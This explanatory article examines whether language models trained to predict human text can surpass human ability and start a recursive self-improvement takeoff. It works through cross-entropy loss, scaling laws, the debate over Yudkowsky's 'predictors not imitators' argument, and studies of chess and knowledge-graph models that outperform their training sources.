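# Can large language models bootstrap into superintelligence? The takeoff argument and the limits of training on human text

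## What does the argument claim?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict which words come next. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude both run on LLMs. Some observers argue that because people wrote most of the text LLMs learn from, an LLM can at best become as able as people, and better hardware will only make it faster. They conclude that it cannot set off a runaway process in which AI keeps building better AI until human intelligence falls far behind. This imitation argument combines a claim about how language models learn with a much older idea about machines that design machines.

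### How a language model learns and writes

*NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) defines LLMs as neural networks that learn from massive amounts of text by predicting the next word or a missing one. A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers, and a large model has billions of them. Training changes those numbers a little at a time to bring the output closer to a target.

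The first and largest stage of training is pretraining. The network receives text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. At each point in a document, it uses the tokens so far to give every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Given the fragment "The capital of Australia is", a model might give 0.7 to "Canberra", 0.2 to "Sydney" and 0.1 to "Melbourne". (The numbers are invented, and a real model spreads its probability over many thousands of tokens.) The training program then computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token the author wrote. If the author wrote "Canberra", the penalty is −ln 0.7, or about 0.36. If the author mistakenly wrote "Sydney", it is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. The program adjusts the network to shrink the penalty slightly, without any separate information about which city is the capital,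 and moves on to the next token.

The whole argument depends on the fact that this penalty pushes pretraining towards matching what people write, errors included. Suppose that 70% of the people who start this sentence end it with Canberra, 20% with Sydney and 10% with Melbourne. The average penalty is then lowest, at about 0.80, when the model's probabilities are exactly 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A model that put 0.99 on Canberra, the right answer, and split the remainder evenly would score about 1.60, twice as bad, because it would be penalised heavily whenever an author wrote Sydney or Melbourne. *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?* (2026) describes the target as the "average or most probable continuation" across many authors and styles of thinking. "Average" is a little loose, since the model learns the whole spread of continuations, including the less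 common ones.

*Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language* (2026) compares the amount of text used to train the largest models to the holdings of the greatest public libraries, while a child in its first years hears at most a few thousand words a day.

A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. It writes by sampling. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. In the Australian example, a base model would write "Sydney" about one time in five. A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the most probable token. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.5 the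 three cities get about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, and as T approaches zero the probability of "Canberra" approaches 1.

Developers then put the base model through post-training, which covers all training after pretraining. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward reflects what human evaluators like. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it comes from a verifier, which is anything that checks answers independently of the model, such as a proof checker or a program's tests. Salvaggio (2026) explains in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the base model produces text, the system checks the answer, and if the answer is right, training makes similar text more likely. He credits RLVR with a number of recent gains, particularly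 in coding and mathematics.

"LLM" can mean a base model or the finished product, and the two learned from different things. The imitation argument applies most directly to the base model.

### Good's machine, and the words that came after it

The idea of a runaway process is decades older than language models. The British mathematician Irving John Good (1962) reasoned that anyone who could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard could probably build one with that of a baby, at many times the expense. A small further increase in cost, he thought, would reach "the baby Newton and better". People could then educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. He expected science to develop explosively at that stage.

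The most widely quoted version came three years later, in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which opens by declaring that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Its central passage, reproduced in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than people can. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and human intelligence would be left far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make. Some later quotations stop there, but Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* includes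 Good's proviso that the machine must be docile enough "to tell us how to keep it under control".

Superintelligence is the usual modern word for what Good called ultraintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best humans in practically every intellectual field. Recursive self-improvement is when AI helps build better AI, which then helps build still better AI. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, trace the concept from Good to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who required that each improvement raise the system's *capacity to improve*, not just its score on some task. They also borrow a scale from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The lowest level is a program that changes its own code without getting better, as some computer viruses do. The next is weak self-improvement, where a system gets better within a fixed method and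 the returns shrink. In strong self-improvement, the method of improvement itself gets better. They judge that no deployed system has convincingly reached the strong form.

The argument does not require a single machine that rewrites its own code. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report largely from Google DeepMind, also includes the case where one generation of AI selects or creates better training data for the next.

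Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence. A fast takeoff takes months or less. Writers disagree widely about how long takeoff would last. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) wrote of human-level AI leading "fairly rapidly" to something far beyond, while Genewein and colleagues leave open whether the transformation would take months or decades. The accounts share the chain that Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, drew from Good's passage, in which each generation of machines creates more intelligent machines.

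### The five steps

With these terms in place, the imitation argument runs as follows.

1. **An LLM learns to reproduce the distribution of human writing.** The distribution is the record of how often each continuation follows each beginning. The pretraining penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match that record, so a perfect student of the data would write just as people write, in the same proportions.

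2. **What reproduces a source cannot exceed it.** If nobody has proved a theorem, no document contains the proof, and a faithful reproduction of human documents will not contain it either. The model can at best converse as well as people do.

3. **Training on its own output adds nothing new.** The model's writing comes out of the distribution it has already learned. Let the model from the example write a million sentences about Australia and train a successor on them, and the successor will learn 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 again, or some slightly garbled version of those numbers.

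4. **Faster hardware gives the same answers sooner.** A chip ten times as fast produces the same essay in a tenth of the time. The probabilities behind each token do not change.

5. **A takeoff needs each generation to be abler than the last.** Human text does not take a model past people, its own text does not take it past itself, and speed leaves its ability where it was. So LLMs cannot start a takeoff.

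The argument depends mostly on step 2. Steps 3 and 4 answer two objections, since someone who accepts that copying has a ceiling may still hope that the model can study its own work or fit more thinking into the same hour. Only step 5 concerns takeoff, and a person can accept it, as I. J. Good could have, without having any opinion about language models.

The list does not include reinforcement learning, so a defender of the argument has to account for it. They could treat it as part of step 3, on the grounds that the model writes every attempt itself and the verifier only selects some of them. They could also restrict the argument to base models, which makes it easier to defend but less interesting, since the systems people worry about have been through post-training.

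### Who holds it

On one online forum, a newcomer asked whether a model that learns from human writing would only get closer to human intelligence without ever passing it. The newcomer reasoned that text records little of what people think, and that the people who wrote it make mistakes and only partly understand the world. It therefore seemed implausible that a model could learn enough about physics from text to discover anything new.

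*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) says of agents that learn by imitation in general that even "a perfect imitator can only perform as well as the source", which is a plain version of step 2. The paper adds that when imitators do beat people, they typically do so by carrying out human actions faster, more reliably and more consistently. This is close to step 4, though it allows for more than speed. The paper still suggests that imitators could be useful as "research assistants" that might help with the problem of making AI safe.

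*Flexible Swarm Learning May Outpace Foundation Models in Essential Tasks* (2025) raises a problem of verification for steps 2 and 3. A system may find patterns that extend beyond its data, but if the data is all it has, even a superintelligent system could not tell which patterns hold beyond it. According to 一色's Japanese summary of the DeepMind report, *Google DeepMindが描く「AGIの次」 超知能に至る4つの経路と6つのボトルネック* (2026), report contributor Alexander Lerchner raises a related doubt. He doubts that a model trained only on science from before Newton could arrive at Einstein's theory of gravity, because it would lack the concepts needed to state the theory, namely calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism.

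For step 3, Salvaggio compares a closed loop with no outside direction to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker, so that the echoes build up into noise. He argues that useful amplification needs varied input, but today's AI agents are many copies of the same trained model.

Step 4 has a counterpart in takeoff theory. *Can Intelligence Explode* (Hutter, 2012) treats a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion as separate things. *Position* (2026), a paper on memory in AI, reaches a conclusion similar to step 5. It argues that a system that grows only because its developers keep feeding it new data cannot improve on its own and can never reach human-level intelligence that way. This is a stricter limit than the one in the imitation argument, which allows that a model may match people.

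Zhang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by different reasoning. They start from the mathematician John von Neumann's idea that machines which build machines have a critical size, below which each machine produces something simpler than itself and above which the process can become explosive. They hypothesize that a similar threshold governs self-improving LLMs, and that crossing it requires introspection, the capacity of a system to simulate its own operations and direct changes at them. They find no evidence that current models fully have this capacity. Their reasoning depends little on imitation, so it could hold even if step 2 is wrong.

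David Silver, who played a central role in the Go-playing program AlphaGo, is probably the best-known person who holds the premise. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports that he sees LLMs as fundamentally limited because they rely on human knowledge. He and Richard Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning, had already written that in mathematics, coding and science "the knowledge extracted from human data is rapidly approaching a limit" (quoted in Crouse, 2025, *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*). Yet Silver founded a company to build superintelligence through trial and error instead of human text. So a person can accept that imitating humans limits LLMs and still expect a takeoff from some other kind of AI.

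*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) rejects a hopeful version of the argument, in which an AI that only predicts and imitates human behaviour might stay at a human level of ability and so never pose the dangers of superhuman agents. Its reason is that developers train an AI to imitate almost all sources of written text, not a single human being.

### Three meanings of "exceed human ability"

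That objection turns on what "human level" means, and the phrase covers at least three standards.

The lowest standard is the average person. Exame's *DeepMind traça os quatro caminhos da IA rumo à superinteligência* (2026) reports that DeepMind researchers define artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as a system with the intelligence of a median human. A system that only imitated people could beat this standard without any new knowledge if it imitated the right people. For example, someone who copies a good cardiologist word for word will sound better informed about hearts than most people.

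A much higher standard is the best person in each field, which is what Good had in mind when he wrote of "any man however clever". No human meets this standard in every field, because the best number theorist is not also the best tax lawyer. A system that only matched the best specialist in every field would have a wider range of expertise than anyone has ever had, without surpassing any specialist in their own subject.

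The highest standard for superintelligence is to surpass all of humanity working together, with its laboratories, division of labour and centuries of accumulated results. Muehlhauser and Salamon used this standard when they wrote of systems far beyond "biological humanity as a whole". Genewein and colleagues set a slightly lower standard, a system more capable than large organisations of humans.

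Step 2 makes a different claim under each reading. "No better than the average person" is a strong claim about a model trained on experts' writing. "No better than the best person in each field" would block Good's argument, because his explosion begins when a machine designs machines better than the cleverest human designer does. "No better than humanity as a whole" is the weakest claim of the three, since a model could outdo every individual researcher and still be no better than humanity as a whole. Whether that would be enough to start a takeoff depends on whether the machine has to outdo one brilliant engineer or the whole company that employs her.

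## Does predicting human text cap a model at human ability?

Steps 1 and 2 of the imitation argument concern what pretraining rewards. Step 1 is close to correct, but it doesn't imply Step 2, which claims that a faithful copy can do no better than its source. Step 2 doesn't follow because a passage can be easy to write but very hard to predict.

### The penalty and its floor

Researchers call the average pretraining penalty the cross-entropy loss. Let p(x) be the true probability that token x comes next in a given context, and q(x) the probability the model gives it. The loss, summed over every token x in the vocabulary, is

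L = −Σ p(x) ln q(x)

A little algebra splits it into two parts:

L = [−Σ p(x) ln p(x)] + [Σ p(x) ln (p(x)/q(x))]

The left bracket is the entropy of the text, meaning how unpredictable the next token remains to someone who knows the exact probabilities. It does not depend on the model, so training cannot change it. The right bracket is the model's divergence from the text, which is never negative and is zero only when q equals p. The lowest possible loss is therefore the entropy, which a model reaches only if it predicts the true distribution. In the Australian example, the entropy is 0.802, and the overconfident model that put 0.99 on Canberra had a divergence of 0.795.

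The split of 70%, 20% and 10% came from lumping all authors together, but a language model also has the text that comes before the sentence. Suppose that 60% of the authors know the capital and always write Canberra. The other 40% guess, writing Canberra 25% of the time, Sydney 50% and Melbourne 25%. Together they produce the same 70%, 20% and 10% split. A model that cannot tell the two groups apart has an average loss of at least 0.802, while one that can tell them apart from the earlier sentences can reduce it to 0.416, about half as much.

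The same holds for anything else that can be inferred from the earlier text. To reach the loss floor on a patient's case notes, a model would have to make the diagnosis before the doctor's letter states it, and if the doctor is about to get it wrong, the model would have to predict that mistake too. So the true distribution is much harder to match than "write the way people write" suggests.

Real models stay above the floor, and they approach it in a fairly regular way. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted this formula, known as a scaling law, to their losses:

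L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, and D is the number of training tokens. A/N^α is the loss due to the network's limited size, which would remain even after perfect training. B/D^β is the loss due to training on a limited amount of text for a limited number of steps. E is the loss that remains when both terms shrink to zero, and Hoffmann and colleagues identify it with the entropy of natural text.

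Their fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Loss is measured in nats, which use natural logarithms, as in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Multiplying the parameters by ten divides the model-size term by about 2.2, and multiplying the text by ten divides the data term by about 1.9. Chinchilla, the model they built to test their predictions, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. Its model-size term is about 0.083 and its data term about 0.163, so the formula puts its loss roughly a quarter of a nat above the floor.

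E is the loss of a perfect predictor, not of a human, and nothing in the formula measures what people can do. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025), which fits the same formula to a different kind of text generator, describes E as a theoretical lower bound that no model can attain. The value 1.69 is also uncertain, because Hoffmann and colleagues found it by extending a curve fitted to models of up to about 16 billion parameters, all trained on their own mixture of web pages, books, news and code. If none of those models could learn some pattern in the text, the fit would have counted that pattern as noise and overestimated E.

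### How people do at the same task

Even if the loss has no marker for human level, researchers can measure how well people do the same task. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people guess the most likely next token in random passages from the web, showing them the right answer after each guess. Over 18,530 guesses, the players averaged 29% accuracy. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, got 56% on the same data, and a model more than a thousand times smaller than GPT-3 beat every player. Practice did not help much. The seven people who made over 500 guesses, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

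Models learn to do more than name the top token, so in another game 54 people estimated which of two candidate tokens was the real one, and with what probability. They did worse than GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 117 million parameters. This is weaker evidence, because some players found the scoring hard to understand and people are bad at stating calibrated probabilities. The earlier guessing game was also flawed, because tokens are often odd fragments of words. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap between people and models shrank considerably.

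GPT-2 predicted text better than people did, even though people wrote far more coherent text. The model is old, so the result is mainly of historical interest. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones, including details that don't affect whether the text makes sense. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that a model can predict text better than people and still plan poorly, and that some of its advantage may come from storing more general knowledge than any person does. Models therefore passed people at the training task years ago without becoming more intelligent than people. This counts against the view that the training task stops at human level, and also against treating a low loss as a measure of intelligence.

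### Harder to predict than to write

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, asked readers to imagine sitting in a box and predicting the next word of all the text on the internet. He argued that the difficulty of this task is not capped at the intelligence of the smartest person who wrote any of the text. One of his examples was a list in which each row gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the two primes.

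A writer can pick the primes 1,009 and 2,003, multiply them to get 2,021,027, and write the three numbers in any order. The order matters a great deal for a model predicting the text, because if the product comes first, the model has to factor it to predict the primes, which is harder than multiplying them.

Suppose a row reads "1009, 2003, 2021027", which is two primes followed by their product. Nobody could know which primes the author would pick, so the best a predictor can do is spread its probability over the candidates. It can then multiply the primes to predict the product. Now suppose the row reads "2021027, 1009, 2003". The product is now unpredictable because it depends on the author's choice of primes. Only one pair of primes gives 2,021,027, so the product determines the rest of the row, but the predictor has to factor it to put a high probability on 1009.

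A predictor that can multiply and divide but not factor gets a larger penalty when the product comes before the primes. There are 1,061 four-digit primes, which make 562,330 different pairs. If the author picks a pair at random and always lists the smaller prime before the larger, a perfect predictor's average penalty for a whole row is ln 562,330, or about 13.2 nats, whether the product comes before or after the primes. The predictor that can't factor can also average 13.2 when the primes come first. When the product comes first, it averages at least 13.2 for the product, plus about 7.0 for the smaller factor if it guesses evenly among the four-digit primes. It could remove that extra penalty only by learning to factor.

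A computer can factor numbers this small instantly. It can also multiply two 300-digit primes instantly, but no publicly known method lets existing computers recover those primes from their product in a practical amount of time. Yudkowsky says GPT models won't succeed with large primes. But he claims that the training task keeps rewarding better factoring long after the predictor has surpassed the person who wrote the list.

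Step 2 goes wrong here. A faithful copy of the whole list contains only rows that its author could have written, so it does not exceed the source. But a user can give the model a product and ask for the rest of the row, and the author could not have supplied a faithful continuation from the product alone.

Some ordinary text has the same property. The results section of a scientific paper reports what happened in an experiment, so a model predicting it from the methods section alone would have to work out how the experiment turned out. The web also holds records of games between chess engines such as Stockfish, which is far stronger than any human player. A model that could find the engines' moves would get a lower loss. Yudkowsky credits Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, with the idea that a model that gets better at predicting text must also get better at predicting whatever produced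 it. In these examples, that includes experiments and chess engines as well as human minds.

Tom Shlomi extended the point about order in a comment on Yudkowsky's post. Texts often give the outcome before the events that led to it. He suggested that if a model learns from chess records that name the winner at the top, a user could get superhuman play by starting a record with the statement that White wins. This may be too optimistic, since White could just as well win because Black plays badly. But he is right that a writer who already knows the answer can put it anywhere in the text, while a predictor has to predict it from the text before it.

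### What a hard task does not prove

Yudkowsky also called it "naked mathematical truth" that the GPT training task is harder than being an actual human. He said it would be surprising if models that learned such a different task ended up thinking the way people do.

The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit replied the next day. He accepted that learning to predict the internet does not imply a cap at human intelligence, but rejected much of the reasoning around it. He wrote that human brains also learn partly by predicting sensory input, and that without limits on resources this task is about as hard as predicting text. He gave the example of a friend who had analysed collision data for the paper that announced the Higgs boson, which he also counted as predicting sensory input, at the end of a long chain of detectors and computers. In his view, people and GPT models differ in the data they get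 and in the limits on their computation, but neither difference makes one task harder in general. The limits could even push a model towards human ways of thinking, because the way to predict someone's systematic mistakes with the least computation is often to go through the same faulty reasoning. This does not apply to random mistakes, which would be like lottery numbers to predict.

*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes a similar comparison with the brain and warns against inferring how a model works inside from the task it was trained on. It describes Anthropic's research on how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The researchers found that the network represents its position in the line along helical curves in a six-dimensional space, and in effect rotates them to compare the position with the length of the line. Predicting a line break is next-token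 prediction, but this mechanism would be very hard to guess from the loss formula.

Kulveit's most important objection, at least for the imitation argument, is that we can infer very little about what a system will manage to do from the task it trains on. Some people try to predict winning lottery numbers, and the impossibility of the task does not make them any cleverer. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, made the same point with a game of rock-paper-scissors in which each player can see the opponent's next move, but only in encrypted form. Winning every time would mean breaking the encryption, which in a sense is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But if a trained player wins 33% of its games, we learn nothing interesting about that player from the difficulty of perfect play.

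This seems right, so Yudkowsky's examples show only that the training task keeps rewarding improvement beyond human ability, not how much of that improvement a real network will achieve. A later review of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* accepted the narrow claim that being human is not enough to solve the task, but disputed that the task is harder than being human. The reviewer also thought the question had become academic by 2024, because developers no longer trained their models only to predict human text.

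### The predictor and the characters it plays

A defender of the imitation argument can accept nearly all of this. Even if a perfect predictor would need superhuman abilities, a perfect predictor of average people would still write like average people, because the ability needed to predict a text is different from the ability shown in the text the model writes. The model in the Australian example has learned something subtle about people if it can spot careless authors, but it still writes "Sydney" half the time when it continues a careless author's document.

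Another commenter on Yudkowsky's post made this point with chess. Suppose developers train a very advanced model on every game people have ever played, but on no games played by computers. To predict what Magnus Carlsen, a former world champion, will do in a given position, the model would need a brilliant understanding of chess. But it would learn to play human chess, and the commenter expected the chess engine Stockfish to crush it.

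Some writers on AI call the trained network a simulator to distinguish its ability from the ability of the characters it simulates. It simulates the authors, speakers and processes that appear in the text as the software samples one token after another. On this view, the simulator is like the laws of physics, and a simulated character is like a person who lives under them. A student's failure in an algebra exam isn't evidence of a limit in the laws of physics. Similarly, a silly answer from a base model may reflect the kind of text the prompt resembled more than the limits of the network.

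Both sides can use the distinction between what a model is able to do and what it shows in its output. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress playing a person she knows very well, who can guess and perform all of that person's mistakes without being prone to them herself. A defender of the cap can answer that only the performance matters for a takeoff. If a network contains everything needed to design a better chip but only ever writes in the voice of engineers who can't design one, nobody gets a better chip from it.

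Asking a model to play a cleverer character may not bring out its hidden ability. Suppose the prompt is the title page of a proof of a famous unsolved problem, by the greatest mathematician of the next century. In the documents people have written, a title page like that introduces science fiction, a joke, or a flawed proof. The better the model is at predicting human text, the more likely it is to continue with one of those. This is probably the best point in the defender's favour, because it means that getting better at the training task can make the hidden ability harder to reach.

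The defence works for text in which a person's own ability determines what comes next, but not for the list of products, the results section or the Stockfish games, where writing a faithful continuation already takes superhuman ability. A perfect predictor given the opening moves of a Stockfish game would continue at Stockfish's strength. Even when all the data comes from people, a model can under some conditions outperform every expert who produced it, an effect researchers call transcendence.

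Christiano agreed that models would become much smarter than people in the limit, but asked whether a model does its most useful thinking *in order to* predict what a person would say, or *by* predicting what a person would say. His test is to have a model predict the outcome of a news story directly, and then have it predict how a person would reason about the outcome step by step. If the second method gives better forecasts, much of the model's ability comes from copying human steps of reasoning, which work for the model for the same reasons they work for people. He thought each method was better in some respects, but that copying the human steps looked more useful for most economically valuable work. If so, the imitation argument describes much of what models do in practice, even though it is wrong about the limit.

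### How far training gets

Yudkowsky, Kulveit and Christiano disagree about much else, but all three accept that the training task has no cap at human level, and the formula for the loss supports this. Real training may still not get a model past that level, and the loss is a poor guide to whether it does, because it weights every token equally. Another comment under Yudkowsky's post gives the example of a sentence about a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of Kenya. Predicting "Kenya" tests a model's knowledge, but the loss gives the same weight to "rainy". So when a model closes part of the quarter-nat gap between Chinchilla and the fitted floor, it may have become better at reasoning, or only at guessing which adjective a writer prefers.

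Computation also limits models. A standard network passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so it does about as much work to predict "the" as to predict the first digit of a 300-digit factor. Yudkowsky observes that people spend hours or days on text that GPT-4 must predict in perhaps 200 steps per token. He offers this as evidence that the task is hard, but it is also a good reason to expect real models to fall well short of the perfect predictor.

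Even if a network learns abilities that no human author had, someone still has to get it to use them in its output. Careful prompting can do some of this. Reinforcement learning is another way, since it rewards the model for correct answers instead of likely ones.

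## Can a model outperform everyone whose text it learned from?

A model can outperform all the people it learned from even when imitation is its only training. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three chess-playing networks on the games of weak and average players. Two of them played better than anyone in their data, so step 2 of the imitation argument is false as a general rule. But these networks surpassed the players by avoiding their mistakes, and there is no sign that they found new ideas about chess.

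Zhang and colleagues test for transcendence by comparing the model's average score with the best expert's. They count everyone who produced training data as an expert, however weak.

### Chess lessons from weak players

The games came from Lichess, a free chess website where people played about a billion games between January and October 2023. Chess ratings measure players' strength from their results, and Zhang and Malach (2024) put the average player at around 1500 in a blog post. Zhang and colleagues made three datasets that excluded players rated above 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively, and trained a network with 50 million parameters on each.

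The networks learned to predict game transcripts such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6" one character at a time. Their training data did not include the board state, the rules or the players' ratings. Zhang and colleagues measured each network's strength by having it play 100 games against each of three levels of the chess engine Stockfish. A network lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

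At a temperature of 0.001, where a network almost always plays its most probable move, the networks with caps of 1000 and 1300 both reached ratings of around 1500, though a later passage of the paper gives about 1450 for the 1000-cap network. The network with a cap of 1500 only reached about the level of the players in its data. Zhang and colleagues tried temperatures up to 1.5, and the first two networks beat their caps only at low temperatures.

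They also used Stockfish to evaluate the moves that the network with the 1000 cap made in 100 games against the weakest of the three levels.

| Temperature | Average chance of winning | Chose Stockfish's top move | Chose one of its top three | Chose one of its top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 37.8% | 22.6% | 44.0% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% | 47.8% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% | 54.3% | 66.9% |

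The average gain was about two percentage points, but most of it came from a few positions, some of which improved by more than five points. This fits the way weak players tend to lose. They play reasonably well until they make a serious blunder at an important moment. A network that avoids the blunder stays in the game, though it would still lose to this opponent more often than it won.

### Why a low temperature works like a vote

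Zhang and Malach explain the result with a story about Ben, who has never played chess and has to play in front of a huge audience of 1000-rated players. They shout out the moves they would make, and Ben always plays the loudest suggestion. Each of them might blunder once or twice in a game, but they rarely all blunder at the same moment, so Ben plays better than any of them would alone.

Lowering the temperature has much the same effect. In symbols, the temperature setting changes the model's probability p(x) for a move x to

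q(x) = p(x)^(1/T) / Σ p(y)^(1/T)

where the sum runs over every possible move y. Suppose that players in some position choose among three moves with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that the model has learned these numbers exactly. At T = 0.5 the exponent is 2, and the squares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. Dividing each by their sum, 0.38, gives about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. At T = 0.1 the exponent is 10, and the first move's probability exceeds 0.99. Zhang and colleagues call this a majority vote, although the winner only needs more support than each of its rivals, not more than half.

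They prove that there would be no gain without the lower temperature. The proof assumes that every expert is equally likely to supply the answer to any given question. A perfect imitator's probabilities are then the average of the experts' probabilities, so its score at T = 1 is the average of their scores, which can't be higher than the best expert's score. If one player finds the best move 60% of the time and another finds it 40% of the time, the model finds it 50% of the time. This proves step 2 under these assumptions.

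As T approaches zero, the model always picks the most popular answer. A second theorem shows that if this beats the best expert, then sampling at every temperature below some threshold beats the best expert too. (The proof uses a slightly different temperature formula, but both formulas pick the most popular answer in the limit.)

The most popular answer can be right even if every expert is usually wrong. Suppose that a position has one good move and two blunders, A and B. Two players each choose the good move 45% of the time, but the rest of the time one plays A and the other plays B. On average, the good move gets 45% and each blunder gets 27.5%. At temperature T = 1, the model plays the good move 45% of the time, no better than either player, but as T approaches zero, that rate approaches 100%.

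Zhang and colleagues prove a similar result for a single expert, rather than a crowd, who always knows the best move but sometimes picks a move at random instead. If the expert picks at random half the time from 20 legal moves, the best move has a probability of 0.525 and each of the others has 0.025. At a low temperature, a model trained on this expert's games almost always picks the best move, so it outperforms the expert.

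In a real game, the vote is partly hypothetical because most positions after about move 15 appear only once in the data. The network can't count how many people chose each move, so it has to estimate what other players would have done from similar positions. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this gap between their theory and their experiment. Judging by the ratings, the estimates seem to have been good enough.

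### When the most popular move is a blunder

Lowering the temperature makes the model choose the most common move more often, whether or not that move is good. Suppose the three probabilities are the same, but the move with 0.5 is a tempting blunder, such as taking a piece the opponent has left as bait, and the move with 0.3 is the best one. The players blunder half the time. The model blunders about two times in three at T = 0.5 and more than 99 times in 100 at T = 0.1, where its chance of playing the best move is 0.6%, down from 30%. At that temperature, it plays this position much worse than the average player it learned from.

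So voting only helps if the players make different mistakes. Zhang and colleagues think this is why the network with the 1500 cap failed. They suggest that a 1000-rated player is roughly a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that the gap between 1500 and 2000 isn't due to random mistakes. If so, 1500-rated players lack understanding that a vote among them can't supply.

To test this, they measured how varied the players' moves were in positions that occurred more than 100 times. They divided the entropy of the moves by the entropy of an even spread over all the legal moves, so the score is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if every legal move is equally common. White has 20 legal first moves, so a split of 50%, 30% and 20% among three of them would score about 0.34. As they had predicted, the data with the 1000 cap was the most varied and the data with the 1500 cap was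 the least.

This is suggestive but not conclusive. Entropy is high when players make different mistakes, but also when they choose different good moves. All three networks also ended up rated near 1500, so perhaps a small network that isn't given the board position can't get much higher, whoever it learns from.

Maia, an earlier family of chess programs that imitate people, also provides some evidence. The weakest version learned from over 10 million games between players rated about 1100. Zhang and Malach report that it consistently plays at around 1500, and its Lichess profile showed a rating of 1582 for slow games. According to Lichess' *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, every version plays above the level it learned from, because playing Maia 1100 is like playing "a committee of 1100-rated players". Some versions imitate players rated around 1500 and 1900,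 so averaging may still help at levels where Zhang and colleagues' third network failed. The comparison isn't exact, because each Maia imitates a narrow band of players rather than everyone below a cap.

Evidence from ordinary language is weaker. Zhang and colleagues asked several language models questions about Wikipedia passages and found that lower temperatures improved the answers. But they compared each model with itself at other temperatures, not with the people who wrote its training text.

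### Learning from whoever knows the subject

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways a model can outperform every source it learned from. One is voting, which the paper calls skill denoising. In skill selection, people know about different subjects, and the model learns each subject mostly from those who know it. In skill generalization, nobody in the data knows the answer, but the model works it out by combining what several people know.

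Abreu and colleagues tested all three in an invented world, so that the models couldn't rely on facts they had already learned. They kept the structure of a database of real facts but had an OpenAI model replace the names with fictional ones. This gave them a knowledge graph, a network of people, places and things joined by facts such as where someone died. It had about 25,000 entries and 54,500 facts. They created simulated experts, each with a partial and often mistaken picture of this world, and generated paragraphs from what each expert believed. They trained models on the paragraphs, then had them complete sentences about the facts.

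In the denoising experiment, every expert was equally likely to write about any part of the graph. With 100 experts who each knew a random 20% of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest, the model gave the right answer over 80% of the time at temperature zero. For a typical fact, about 20 experts give the right answer and the other 80 give many different wrong ones, so the right answer can be the most common even though only a fifth of the experts give it. At temperature 1, models in this experiment did about as well as a single expert.

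Real people's mistakes are rarely so scattered. Non-lawyers who are wrong about a point of law have often heard the same myth, and if there are enough of them, the myth will be the most common answer. Abreu and colleagues argue that a model can still learn the right answer if lawyers write about law more than other people do.

Suppose a lawyer gets 90% of legal questions right but only 10% of questions about cryptography, and a cryptographer does the reverse. Each would score 50% on an even mix of the two. Now suppose each writes nine in ten of the texts about their own subject, and the other writes the rest. A model that imitates these texts perfectly will be right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time in both subjects, even without a low sampling temperature.

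Here a faithful copy beats every one of its sources, which step 2 rules out. The example doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues' first theorem, because that theorem assumed that all experts are equally likely to answer every question. Abreu and colleagues prove that with two experts, a and b, a perfect imitator can beat both only if

E[(r_a(x) − r_b(x)) × (g(a|x) − g(b|x))] > 0

Here r_a(x) is how well expert a does on question x, g(a|x) is the probability that a text about x comes from a, and E is the average over the test questions. In other words, the expert who is better at a question must also tend to write about it more. In the example, the left side is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 for both subjects.

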